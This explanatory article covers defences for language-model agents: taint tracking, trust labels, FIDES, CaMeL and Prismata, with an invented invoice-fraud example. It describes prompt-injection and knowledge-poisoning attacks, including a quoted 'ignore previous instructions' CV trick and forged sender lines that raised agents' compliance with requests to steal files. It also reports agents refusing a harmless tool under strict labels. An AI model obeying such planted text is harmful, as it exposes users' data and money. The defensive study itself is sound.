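# Taint tracking and contradiction detection across sources of differing trust in language-model agents

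## What are taint tracking and contradiction detection, and which attacks are they meant to stop?

Taint tracking and contradiction detection are two methods for protecting language-model agents from text that an attacker may have written. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, read their results and act. Its sources may include its user's messages, a company database, incoming email, web pages and notes it stored earlier. These sources differ greatly in how easily an outsider can write to them. Anyone with an email account can send the agent an email, but changing a signed supplier record takes a stolen key or a dishonest employee.

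Taint tracking labels each piece of text by how much the system's operator trusts its origin, and carries that label over to everything the agent derives from the text. Contradiction detection compares claims from different sources. If a source with little evidence of its authorship beyond its own claim contradicts one with strong evidence, the system treats the disagreement as a sign of forgery.

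### How text reaches the model

Agents typically follow a pattern called ReAct, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation. The developer supplies a system message that sets out the agent's role and lists its tools, and the user supplies a task. The model writes its reasoning about the current state, then names a tool and fills in its arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or meets a stopping condition. Because results accumulate in the input, an email the agent opened in its second step can still affect a payment it makes in its fifth.

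Many agents and chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. An encoder turns the user's query *q* into a vector f_Q(q), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each document *d* in the collection has its own vector f_D(d). The retriever scores every document by the similarity of the two vectors, s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d)), and passes the *k* highest-scoring documents to the model, which treats them as evidence by default. The score does not depend on who wrote the document.

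The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark each stretch as the system message, the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own earlier reasoning. They also train the model to give these roles different authority, so that it can use information from a tool's output but should not obey instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on the tags to identify the source of a passage. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user tags. The passages written in the style of reasoning still registered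 as reasoning, at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%, so style outweighed the tag. The gardening test ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, but the team found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Prompt injection can be compared with SQL injection, an older web attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent safeguard. A database engine handles commands and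 data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training it to favour some tokens over others makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Planted instructions and planted claims

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system does so. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave an early account of the attack and demonstrated it on systems including Bing's GPT-4 chat. The attack is more dangerous once the model has tools. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can change which tool an agent selects, what arguments it supplies,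 and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement where the agent will retrieve it, and the agent then answers or acts as if the statement were true. *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls the planted material "declarative misinformation" and distinguishes it from prompt injection because it contains no instructions.

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per target question in a database of millions and got the answer they wanted 90% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues describe each planted passage as having two parts. One is meant to get the passage retrieved, and in the simplest version it just repeats the expected question. The other states the false answer in the tone of an encyclopedia.

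In a real case that took even less skill, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website claiming that he was a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The OECD's incident database entry *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the invented facts as true.

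A false claim about a hot-dog title is harmless, but false claims can also change what an agent does. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies agents that look for and exploit software vulnerabilities, and finds that poisoned public security advice changed the exploits they attempted. Whether an agent adopted a false claim depended heavily on what it could use to refute it. The agents rejected false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities, but consistently adopted false claims that concerned vulnerabilities newer than their training data and could only have been tested on a running system.

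Some hostile text contains neither an order nor a claim specific enough to check. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) discuss a scientific paper that tells an AI reviewer how highly leading experts regard it. This vague praise may raise the paper's score, and they call the tactic judgment manipulation. A contradiction check would be of little use here, since such praise seldom conflicts with any record.

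### Why a filter for instructions misses a false claim

A common defence is to screen incoming text with a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Such classifiers can do this well and still miss almost all poisoned knowledge. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to detect attacks in retrieved text, given the user's query. On Rai's own test set, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. On 300 passages of the PoisonedRAG type, it caught two, and a keyword filter caught none. Before Rai trained it, the model had caught 14.3% of them, so learning to recognise instructions seems to have made it worse at detecting other kinds of attack.

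Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found the same gap in a memory system for agents. Its four-stage filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in one benchmark but rejected none of 360 planted memories. In one of these, a short, friendly exchange, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant answers 15, when the correct number is 20. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, so the filter could reject the memory only if it already knew the correct number, which is what the memory is meant to supply. The planted texts made up only 1.2% of the collection, but accuracy on a set of 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%.

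Both papers are single-author preprints, and Karunanidhi tested their own product. Rai's training and test data also came from the same generator, which probably inflates the 99.4% result. But the case against the filters hardly depends on the exact figures, because a detector trained on the form of an attack has nothing to detect when the attack has the form of an ordinary statement.

A partial solution is to check documents against what the model learned in training. One stage of the filter that Bin Munir and colleagues built has a model answer the question without any documents, then drops documents that strongly contradict this answer. That may work for the capital of a country, but it cannot work for the number of playlists on a private account or a supplier's bank details, because the model has no reliable information about them. Claims about such facts have to be compared with another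 source, preferably one that the attacker could not have written.

### Origin, agreement and truth

Taint tracking comes from program security, where engineers call it taint analysis. A source is any point where outside data enters a program, such as a field in a web form. A sink is an operation where bad data can do damage, such as running a database command. The analysis labels data "tainted" as it enters, and every value the program copies or computes from that data inherits the label. A step that checks a value can remove its label. If a value is still tainted when it reaches a sink, the program stops or raises a warning. The programming language Perl has long had a mode that works roughly this way. The analysis assigns the label by the data's origin, not its content, so a customer's ordinary surname gets the same label as an attempted SQL injection.

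The idea applies to agents fairly easily. The sources are the places from which text enters the agent, and the sinks are tool calls with consequences, such as making a payment, sending a message or executing code. Qu and colleagues want systems to mark secrets such as passwords as sensitive when the agent reads them, and to block any tool call that would send them to an unauthorised recipient. To protect against forged text, the system marks material that an outsider could have written and checks whether it reaches a sink. The hard part is tracking marked material between source and sink, because a conventional program copies values through instructions that an analyst can follow one at a time, whereas a language model takes in its whole input and writes something new.

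Taint tracking shows where a piece of text came from and what it may affect, while a contradiction check shows whether the text agrees with more trusted sources. Taint tracking is the main defense against planted instructions, because an order to forward all files to a stranger makes no claim that a record could contradict. Both methods can be used against a planted claim if a more trusted source covers the same fact.

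Neither method establishes what is true. Karunanidhi notes that a trust label describes the channel by which a text arrived, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. For example, a clerk can mistype an account number into the official record, and a stranger's web page can give the right opening hours. A system can assign these labels without knowing the facts because it needs to know only the channel. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction alone does not show which. How strongly it suggests forgery depends on how often honest sources disagree.

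### A running example

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. A supplier, Harrow Paper, has sent an invoice for £12,000, and the agent has to decide which bank account to pay. It has two sources. The company's supplier record, which the finance department signed eight months ago, gives an account ending in 4417. An email that arrived this morning, apparently from Harrow Paper, says the firm has changed banks and its account now ends in 9032. The sink is the call to the payment tool, and a transfer to the wrong account may be irreversible.

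If the email only announces a new account number that is false, it is knowledge poisoning. If it also tells the agent to update the supplier record and pay the invoice at once without asking the finance department, it is an indirect prompt injection as well. A filter for instructions might catch the second version, but the first would look to it like any other business email.

The email may also be genuine. Suppliers do change banks and often tell their customers by email. If the email is genuine, the signed record is out of date, and an agent that relies on the record will send £12,000 to an account Harrow Paper no longer uses.

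## How does a document get its trust label, and can the label be forged?

Before an agent can compare Harrow Paper's email with the supplier record, the system around it has to mark the email as untrusted and the record as trusted. The system can't rely on a document's own description of its source, since an attacker can also write "from the finance department". Systems therefore base the label on where the agent found the document, which tool fetched it, who signed it, or where it sits on a web page. Some use a language model to assign the label. Each method gives an attacker something different to forge or steal.

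### Labels from channels and tools

The simplest method is to label text by the channel it arrives on. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) groups channels into four "rings" of decreasing trust: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web or tool results. The operator assigns each channel to a ring in advance, and ordinary code labels the text with that ring when it arrives, so the wording of the text has no effect on its label.

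To give text a false label, an attacker has to get it into a more trusted channel. The attacker could steal the password of someone who can write there, but it is often easier to get that person to copy the text in. When a user pastes a web page into the chat, for example, the page's text gets the user's trust label. Shkolnikov describes a variant with separate rings for the user's request and for pasted data, so the system can carry out an action the user asks for but refuse the same action when the instruction comes from the pasted data. This requires an interface that keeps the two separate, which an ordinary chat box does not do.

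A system can also assign labels by a fixed rule for each tool. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. When a server supplies no labels, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests that the agent's software treat a tool's results as untrusted if the developer has declared the tool "open-world", meaning that it draws on outside sources. An attacker could defeat this rule by running the server and declaring the tool closed, or by writing to a data store that the software wrongly treats as closed.

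### GitHub's rule and the format of its labels

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read code repositories on GitHub, which may be public or private. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label the server's results for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read the data). By Microsoft's summary, files and issues (bug reports or requests) from public repositories are labelled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labelled private and trusted. Almost anyone can post an issue in a public repository.

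The documentation for GitHub's labelling code, on pkg.go.dev, is stricter and gives rules for each tool. Files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can add them. Issues are untrusted, even in private repositories. The logs of automated jobs are also untrusted, because they repeat text from downloads and other places an attacker can influence. Some data, such as branch names and releases, is trusted even in a public repository because creating it requires permission to change the repository (push access).

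The labels travel in a metadata field called `_meta`, which MCP provides on both tool calls and tool results. Inside it is a JSON object whose keys say which part of the data each label covers. An invented result containing both Harrow Paper's email and the supplier record might carry this:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {"integrity": "untrusted",
          "confidentiality": "private"},
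    "$.record.account": {"integrity": "trusted",
                         "confidentiality": "private"}
  }
}
```

The `$` key labels the whole result, and the longer key overrides that label for one field. A part without a label takes the label of whatever contains it. GitHub's server uses only the `$` key, so a search that returns twenty issues gets one label for all of them. The agent's software reads these labels and checks them before each tool call. It has to trust the server that supplied them, because a dishonest server can label untrusted content "trusted".

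Suppose a developer copies setup instructions from a blog into a file in a private repository, and the blog's author has hidden a command to the agent in them. When the agent fetches the file, GitHub's server labels it private and trusted because a collaborator added it. The hidden command therefore arrives with the same trust label as the company's own code. The attacker doesn't need access to the repository, only a page that someone with access would want to copy. The label correctly reflects who added the file, but it doesn't give the agent the information it needs about who wrote the text.

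If the developer had pasted the same text into an issue, the server would have labelled it untrusted. GitHub already treats job logs as untrusted because they contain text written by other people, and the same reasoning applies to files with copied text or third-party code. Labelling every file untrusted would solve this problem, but it would leave an agent working on private code with almost nothing it could trust.

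GitHub has finer controls based on who wrote the content. GitHub (2025) describes a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which shows the agent only content from collaborators with push access. A separate feature, integrity filtering, lets developers set a minimum level for what the agent sees (merged, approved, unapproved or none) and name users to trust or block. The default minimum is "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private ones, so the copied blog post would pass the filter. An attacker who takes over a collaborator's account would also get that person's level of trust.

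### Labels from the structure of a web page

Web pages are harder to label because one address can serve text from many authors. A shop's "Buy" button, a stranger's review and an advertisement may all appear on the same page. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from UC Berkeley that labels each part of a page separately, using its place in the page's structure.

A browser stores a page as a tree of nested elements. Prismata has a language model work down this tree and label each element as belonging to the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. Prismata shows the model only the element and those that enclose it. If the model reaches a section headed "Reviews", it labels everything inside as user content without reading the reviews. Nothing inside can receive a more trusted label than the section itself.

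A second check covers buttons, links and form fields. For each one, a model receives the user's task and the path from the root to the element, and decides whether the task calls for using it. Prismata applies the stricter of the two results. Ordinary code then removes or disables the forbidden elements before the agent receives the page, and rejects any attempt to use them.

To influence both checks, an attacker has to place text on the path to a button or link, with no heading or other cue before it to mark the content as someone else's. Villa and colleagues looked for such places on 5,664 pages. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 led on to something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no cue. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links and 15 were buttons or other controls. Such places seem to be rare, though the counts depend on the accuracy of the language models that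 did the annotation. The system assumes that the site itself is honest, since someone who controls its code can write any cues they like.

In the main tests, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini worked on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites, while pop-ups tried to lure it into clicking:

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
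| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The defense also held against adaptive versions of the pop-ups. But pop-ups are a favourable case, because the agent doesn't need them and Prismata can delete them. When the task is to buy the best-reviewed product, the agent has to read the reviews. Prismata makes them read-only, which stops the agent from replying to one with a credit card number but doesn't stop a fake review from changing what the agent buys. Villa and colleagues place that attack outside the system's scope.

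Prismata relies on a model's judgement but restricts what the model reads while judging. Without that restriction, an attacker could manipulate the judgement by controlling only the text being judged. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls this a circular dependency because injected text that can manipulate the agent may also manipulate the model guarding it.

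### Labels in code and labels in the prompt

Code outside the model checks GitHub's and Prismata's labels, so they work even if the agent ignores them. Another approach is to write the label into the prompt, next to the text it describes, and ask the model to take account of it. Shkolnikov objects to leaving enforcement to the model, because an old rule of computer security requires the component that enforces access to be tamper-proof, always in use and small enough to verify. An instruction in a prompt meets none of these requirements, since later text can override it or the model can overlook it. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes building the trust levels into the model's architecture, so that the model suppresses content from the lowest level however it is worded. The application must still assign each text to the right level.

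Even a genuine label in the prompt can mislead the model. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested whether presenting untrusted text as a tool's output would make models more wary of it, and found that in some cases it made them less wary. The paper tentatively suggests that models learn to trust tool results because those in training data are usually correct.

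An attacker can also write a competing label. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested this on agents that receive messages from other agents. The "envelope" is the text around a message that describes its sender and how far to trust it. In each run, an attacking agent asked the target to install a tool that would steal a decoy file. Han compared a weak label, which only identified the message as coming from another agent, with a strong one, which marked it as untrusted and included an instruction not to follow any instructions inside it. The strong label was paired with a matching statement in the system prompt. Half the attacks began with a forged line presenting the message as coming directly from the user.

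Han ran each of these four combinations 20 times on each pairing of three agent programs and five models, for 1,200 runs in all. The table shows the share of runs in which the model did not refuse the request, pooled over the five models.

| Agent program | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
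| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

On Claude Code, one forged line raised compliance from 13% to 52% and eliminated the strong label's advantage over the weak one. On OpenClaw, the strong label remained effective. The models also differed greatly. On Claude Code with the strong label, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance rose from 10% to 85%, while Qwen3.8-Max refused every time. Compliance did not always end in theft, because the agent programs' own safeguards stopped many attacks that the model had accepted.

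The exact percentages may be unreliable because Han ran the conditions one after another rather than in random order, and results on this setup can drift. When Han repeated an earlier test of OpenClaw without labels, the rate of successful theft was 73% instead of 35%. The direction of the Claude Code result is easier to believe because it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a speaker by cues in the text. Those cues include style and explicit statements that a passage comes from the user, such as Han's forged line.

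Strong labels can also make agents refuse harmless requests. Han asked agents to register a harmless calculator tool, again through a message from another agent. On Claude Code, the model GLM-5.3 registered the tool every time without a label and refused all 20 times with the strong one.

### Why the trust-ring prompts did better

Shkolnikov also writes labels into the prompt, but reports much better results. With an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model, the share of injected instructions that failed rose from 27% to 94%. It was still 87% when another model that knew about the defense devised new attacks. The way the labels are written may partly explain the better results. Code wraps each block of text in markers containing a nonce, a random string that changes with every request, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat any label outside such markers as a forgery. An attacker who can't predict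 the nonce can't copy the markers, whereas Han's agents had no comparable way to recognise a false header.

Probably more important, the model first rewrites each less trusted source as plain statements, dropping commands and claimed identities, and answers from those statements instead of the raw text. A line like Han's should disappear at this stage. In a small test of the separate parts, with 12 attacks per setting, the labels alone let through 25% of attacks in the worst setting, while the rewriting alone stopped them all.

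The two studies also measured different things. Shkolnikov's attacks mostly tried to change a written answer, for example by turning a summary into a haiku, and code outside the model decided whether any action could go ahead. Han's attacks tried to make a working agent install software. Shkolnikov tested one model and did not test forged labels as a separate condition, so the 94% doesn't show that the nonce would have defeated Han's forgery. A nonce also doesn't prevent text from sounding like the user, which may be enough, according to Ye and colleagues.

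### What a signature proves

Han calls a label in the envelope a claim about where a message came from, and argues that it becomes evidence only when authenticated outside the text, for example with a digital signature. To sign a document, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of it and combines this with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the document, and the check fails if even one digit of an account number has changed.

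An attacker who wants a false signature has to steal the private key, trick its owner into signing, or get the agent's software to accept the wrong public key. The last may be the easiest. Mail servers commonly sign outgoing email on behalf of their domain, so a fraudster who registers a domain resembling Harrow Paper's can send email with a valid signature. The software has to check that the signature is valid and belongs to the domain on file for Harrow Paper. It also has to act on the result itself rather than just write "signature verified" into the prompt, because an attacker can write the same words.

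A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or that the signer is the right authority on the subject. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, give the example of a buyer who claims a refund of $1,074.99 when the platform's order record allows $899.99. The buyer may really have written the claim, but doesn't set the refund. Zhang and colleagues note that if a source makes a false claim about something it does have authority over, detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

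Harrow Paper is the authority on its own bank account. The finance department's signature on the supplier record proves that the department entered the account ending in 4417 eight months ago and that nobody has changed the entry since. It can't prove that the number was right then or that the account is still open. A valid signature from Harrow Paper's domain would be good evidence that the new email came through the firm's mail system, but an email sent by an intruder from an employee's mailbox would also carry a valid signature. The agent could then have two properly signed documents that give different account numbers.

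## How do trust labels move through retrieval, tool calls and generated text?

After the software around the agent labels the supplier record trusted and the email untrusted, it must also label whatever the agent produces from them, including the call that pays Harrow Paper. The rules for this come from information-flow control, the branch of computer security that includes taint tracking. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts these rules to language-model agents and describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies them.

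### How two labels combine

The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and places trusted below untrusted, written T ⊑ U. A lower label means fewer restrictions, so an agent may use trusted data anywhere it may use untrusted data, but not the reverse. When the agent derives something from two inputs, the system gives the result their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both:

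- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input is therefore enough to make the output untrusted. Labels with an order and a join of this kind form a lattice if they also have a "meet", the highest label at or below both inputs. FIDES never uses the meet. Some papers place trusted at the top of the order instead. *SPA* (2026), which describes an agent with a verifier that checks its plans against the labels, combines integrity labels with the meet and gets the same results.

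In a richer scheme, each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and the join is the union of the sets. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, any of the four could have influenced a summary of both. A larger set sits higher in the order because more people could have tampered with the data. With only two labels, an email from Harrow Paper's verified domain has to rank with either the company's own records or a stranger's email. Sets of writers allow levels in between, so a company could let the supplier's emails affect when the agent books a delivery but not where it sends money.

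A confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data, and joining two labels takes their intersection. In Microsoft's example, an agent is answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't cleared to see it, has written to ask about it. A reply based on both emails gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. A full label in FIDES pairs an integrity label with a confidentiality label, and the system joins each separately.

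Dorothy Denning set out the lattice model of information flow in 1976. In the same decade, Kenneth Biba worked out rules for integrity, including a "low watermark" policy that lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. An agent under FIDES behaves in much the same way.

### The labelled loop

In its basic form, FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. It maintains a context label, which is the join of the labels on everything in the model's input so far. The system message and the user's request normally start it off as trusted. Each turn of the loop then goes as follows:

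1. A tool returns a result. FIDES labels it with the join of the labels on the data the tool read, on the decision to call the tool, and on the arguments of the call.
2. FIDES adds the result to the model's input and joins its label into the context label.
3. The model reads the whole input and writes either a final answer or another tool call. FIDES gives this output the label of everything the model read.
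4. If the output is a tool call, code outside the model compares its labels with the policy for that tool. The call runs only if it satisfies the policy.

The third step is deliberately crude because FIDES can't determine exactly whether the model ignored the untrusted email. It therefore treats every output as affected by every input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes more precise "flow arithmetic" for language models as an open problem. Some researchers try to estimate which inputs mattered, but FIDES doesn't depend on such estimates.

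If a search returns five documents and one is untrusted, the model's next output is untrusted, even when the other four are signed records. If a tenth of a collection is untrusted and the retriever ignores trust when it ranks documents, the chance that all five results are trusted is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. Roughly two searches in five would therefore taint the context.

The order of the steps also matters, because the first rule includes the label on the decision to make the call. If the agent reads the email and then looks up the signed supplier record, FIDES labels the result untrusted too, because the email could have influenced which record the agent looked up. A fraudster who can't alter the records might still steer the agent to another company's record.

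### The invoice, step by step

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Harrow Paper £12,000, and the agent checks the supplier record before it searches the inbox. With both kinds of integrity label, the loop runs like this:

| Event | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards | Possible writers of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the payment | T | T | user |
| Agent reads the record (account 4417) | T | T ⊔ T = T | user, finance |
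| Agent reads the email (account 9032) | U | T ⊔ U = U | user, finance, any outsider |
| Model proposes a payment | U | U | user, finance, any outsider |

Payment is a consequential action, and Costa and colleagues' policy for such actions requires the decision to call the tool and all the arguments to be trusted. The proposed payment is labelled U, which is not at or below T, so the code blocks it. In the version with writers, the policy would allow a payment only if its set of writers was contained in {user, finance}, so including "any outsider" would block it.

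The code blocks the payment whichever account the model chose. Even if the model copied 4417 from the signed record and the email had no effect on its choice, the call would still carry the label U, because the email was in the model's input when it wrote the call. The same payment would have gone through if the agent had made it before opening the inbox.

The basic loop stops the fraud, but it also stops the agent from paying anyone after reading its email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls this problem label explosion, in which restrictive labels spread to nearly everything and no longer distinguish anything. The rest of FIDES is meant to keep the context trusted for longer.

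### Hiding untrusted text from the main model

FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's input. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label on each part with the context label. If adding a part would raise the context label, FIDES stores that part in memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body#`. The model can pass this name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the real contents when it runs the call. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the main model can do so without reading any of them.

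Many tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES sends the text and a question from the main model to an isolated, or quarantined, model. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the email to make a payment can at most cause it to write about making a payment. FIDES stores the isolated model's answer in another variable. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern".

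The answer inherits the labels of the text it came from. *SPA* applies the same rule to a summary of an untrusted email, because an attacker could otherwise use the isolated model to "launder" text into a trusted value. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools. A secondary model can call them even after reading untrusted data, because the model's label falls as it reads and the checks on each call then limit what it can do.

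In the invoice case, the main model now receives the record with account 4417 and a variable in place of the email body. The context label is still T, so the agent may pay account 4417. The fraudster gets nothing, but the agent would also miss a genuine change of bank.

A hidden variable can still cause harm if the policy is too loose. Suppose the user says, "Pay Harrow Paper, and use the bank details in their latest email." The main model could have the isolated model extract the account number, then pass the resulting variable to the payment tool. The main model made the decision to pay in a trusted context, but the account number is untrusted. The policy described above would refuse the call because it checks every argument. In their experiments, however, Costa and colleagues used a weaker policy for most consequential tools, including the one for sending money. It checked only the decision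 to call the tool and ignored the labels on the arguments, so the agent could pay £12,000 into account 9032 without violating the policy.

The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer choose which arguments must be trusted. For a payment, these should include the account number and probably the amount, but might not need to include the reference line on the bank statement.

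### How much a short answer can carry

Sometimes the main model must learn something from the untrusted text before it can choose its next step. It can open a variable, but this taints the context. As a compromise, FIDES can have the isolated model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the model generate only tokens that fit it.

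FIDES records the format in the label. It orders formats by how much information they can hold, with yes/no below a fixed list and a fixed list below free text. A yes/no answer about the email would get the label (U, bool), where "bool" means a true-or-false value. That answer carries at most one bit, while a choice among eight options carries at most three and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then accept a (U, bool) value for an action where it would refuse an untrusted string, because an instruction such as "forward all files to this address" can't fit into one bit. This is a limited form of endorsement, the deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

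For the invoice, the main model might request a yes-or-no answer on whether the email announces a change of bank account. If the answer is yes, the agent holds the payment and contacts the finance department. An attacker who controls the answer can then delay a payment but can't redirect one. If the agent's plan were instead to update the supplier record on a yes, that one bit would be enough to redirect the money.

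In a worked example from Costa and colleagues, a single bit determines whether an agent books a hotel. The user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. An isolated model reads the ratings and reviews, and the main model receives only the word "true" and makes the booking. A review that misled the isolated model about the rating could have caused that booking, even if the main model never received any instruction from the review.

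The label also doesn't record how many questions the agent has asked. Joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, although the two answers together carry two bits. An eight-digit account number holds about 27 bits, so 27 yes/no answers could convey all of it and still have the label (U, bool). An attacker would need the main model to ask such a series of questions, which is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, a developer who relies on this form of endorsement should limit the number of questions as well as the format of each answer.

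### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a main model from an isolated one, but has the main model write a program before it sees any data. The main model reads only the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An invented program for the invoice might look like this:

```
record  = get_supplier_record("Harrow Paper")
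email   = get_latest_email("Harrow Paper")
claimed = ask_isolated_model("Which account?", email)
show_user(claimed)
pay(record.account, 12000)
```

The interpreter labels `record.account` as coming from the signed record and `claimed` as coming from the email, so it can allow the payment on the last line even though the program has already fetched the email. If the last line used `claimed` instead, a policy requiring a trusted account number would block the payment. In the basic loop, by contrast, every value the model writes after reading the email gets the same label.

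*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods for agents, describes this as separating control flow (which actions run and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). This separation lets the email supply a value but not add a line to the program.

CaMeL is less flexible because, according to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run. A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" is hard to handle because nobody can write the plan before reading the list. FIDES lets the main model open the variable that holds the list, but this taints the context, so later calls to sensitive tools will fail the check.

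### What the labels guarantee

FIDES controls direct flows of data. If the labels are right and the policy is suitable, no text from an untrusted source can reach a model that then makes a consequential tool call, and no secret can pass into a message to someone who isn't allowed to read it. This guarantee holds however persuasive the text is, because the code checks only the labels. It assumes that the user, the main model's software and the tools are trustworthy. An attack hidden in a file that the system has wrongly labelled trusted would pass every check.

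Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns the sequence of tool calls an agent made in a given run. Suppose the same calls were run on two possible states of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, so that an outsider can't tell them apart. Explicit secrecy requires the resulting states to look the same to the outsider as well.

The definition holds the series of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider might learn from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the agent consults a confidential list of suppliers under investigation and delays payment to anyone on it. The list never appears in a message, but a supplier whose payment is late may guess the reason. The proof also doesn't cover timing or message length.

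A stronger property, non-interference, would require that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe, through either the data or the choice of action. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because once a tool that might have read a secret had run, the system would have to forbid every tool that might write something public. An agent that had looked up Harrow Paper's confidential record could not email an outsider for the rest of the session, whatever the email contained. TaintDroid, an older system that tracks private data in Android phones, also settles for a weaker property than non-interference, as FIDES does.

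Integrity has a similar gap, as an example from Costa and colleagues shows. The user asks an agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES hides the channel names and message text in variables, but the main model can still count the messages. It finds a channel with none and adds Alice. Anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the outcome with a single message, even though the model would not have seen its text.

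The guarantee also doesn't cover false or manipulated text that leaves the agent's actions unchanged. An instruction in an email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent will then send on. One attack in the tests made an agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES keeps such text labelled untrusted, so an application could show a warning or withhold it. But if the application withheld all untrusted recommendations, the user would also lose the honest ones from outside sources.

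### Tests on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The 21 succeeded because the main model could open the hidden variables and, without policy checks, act on their contents. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

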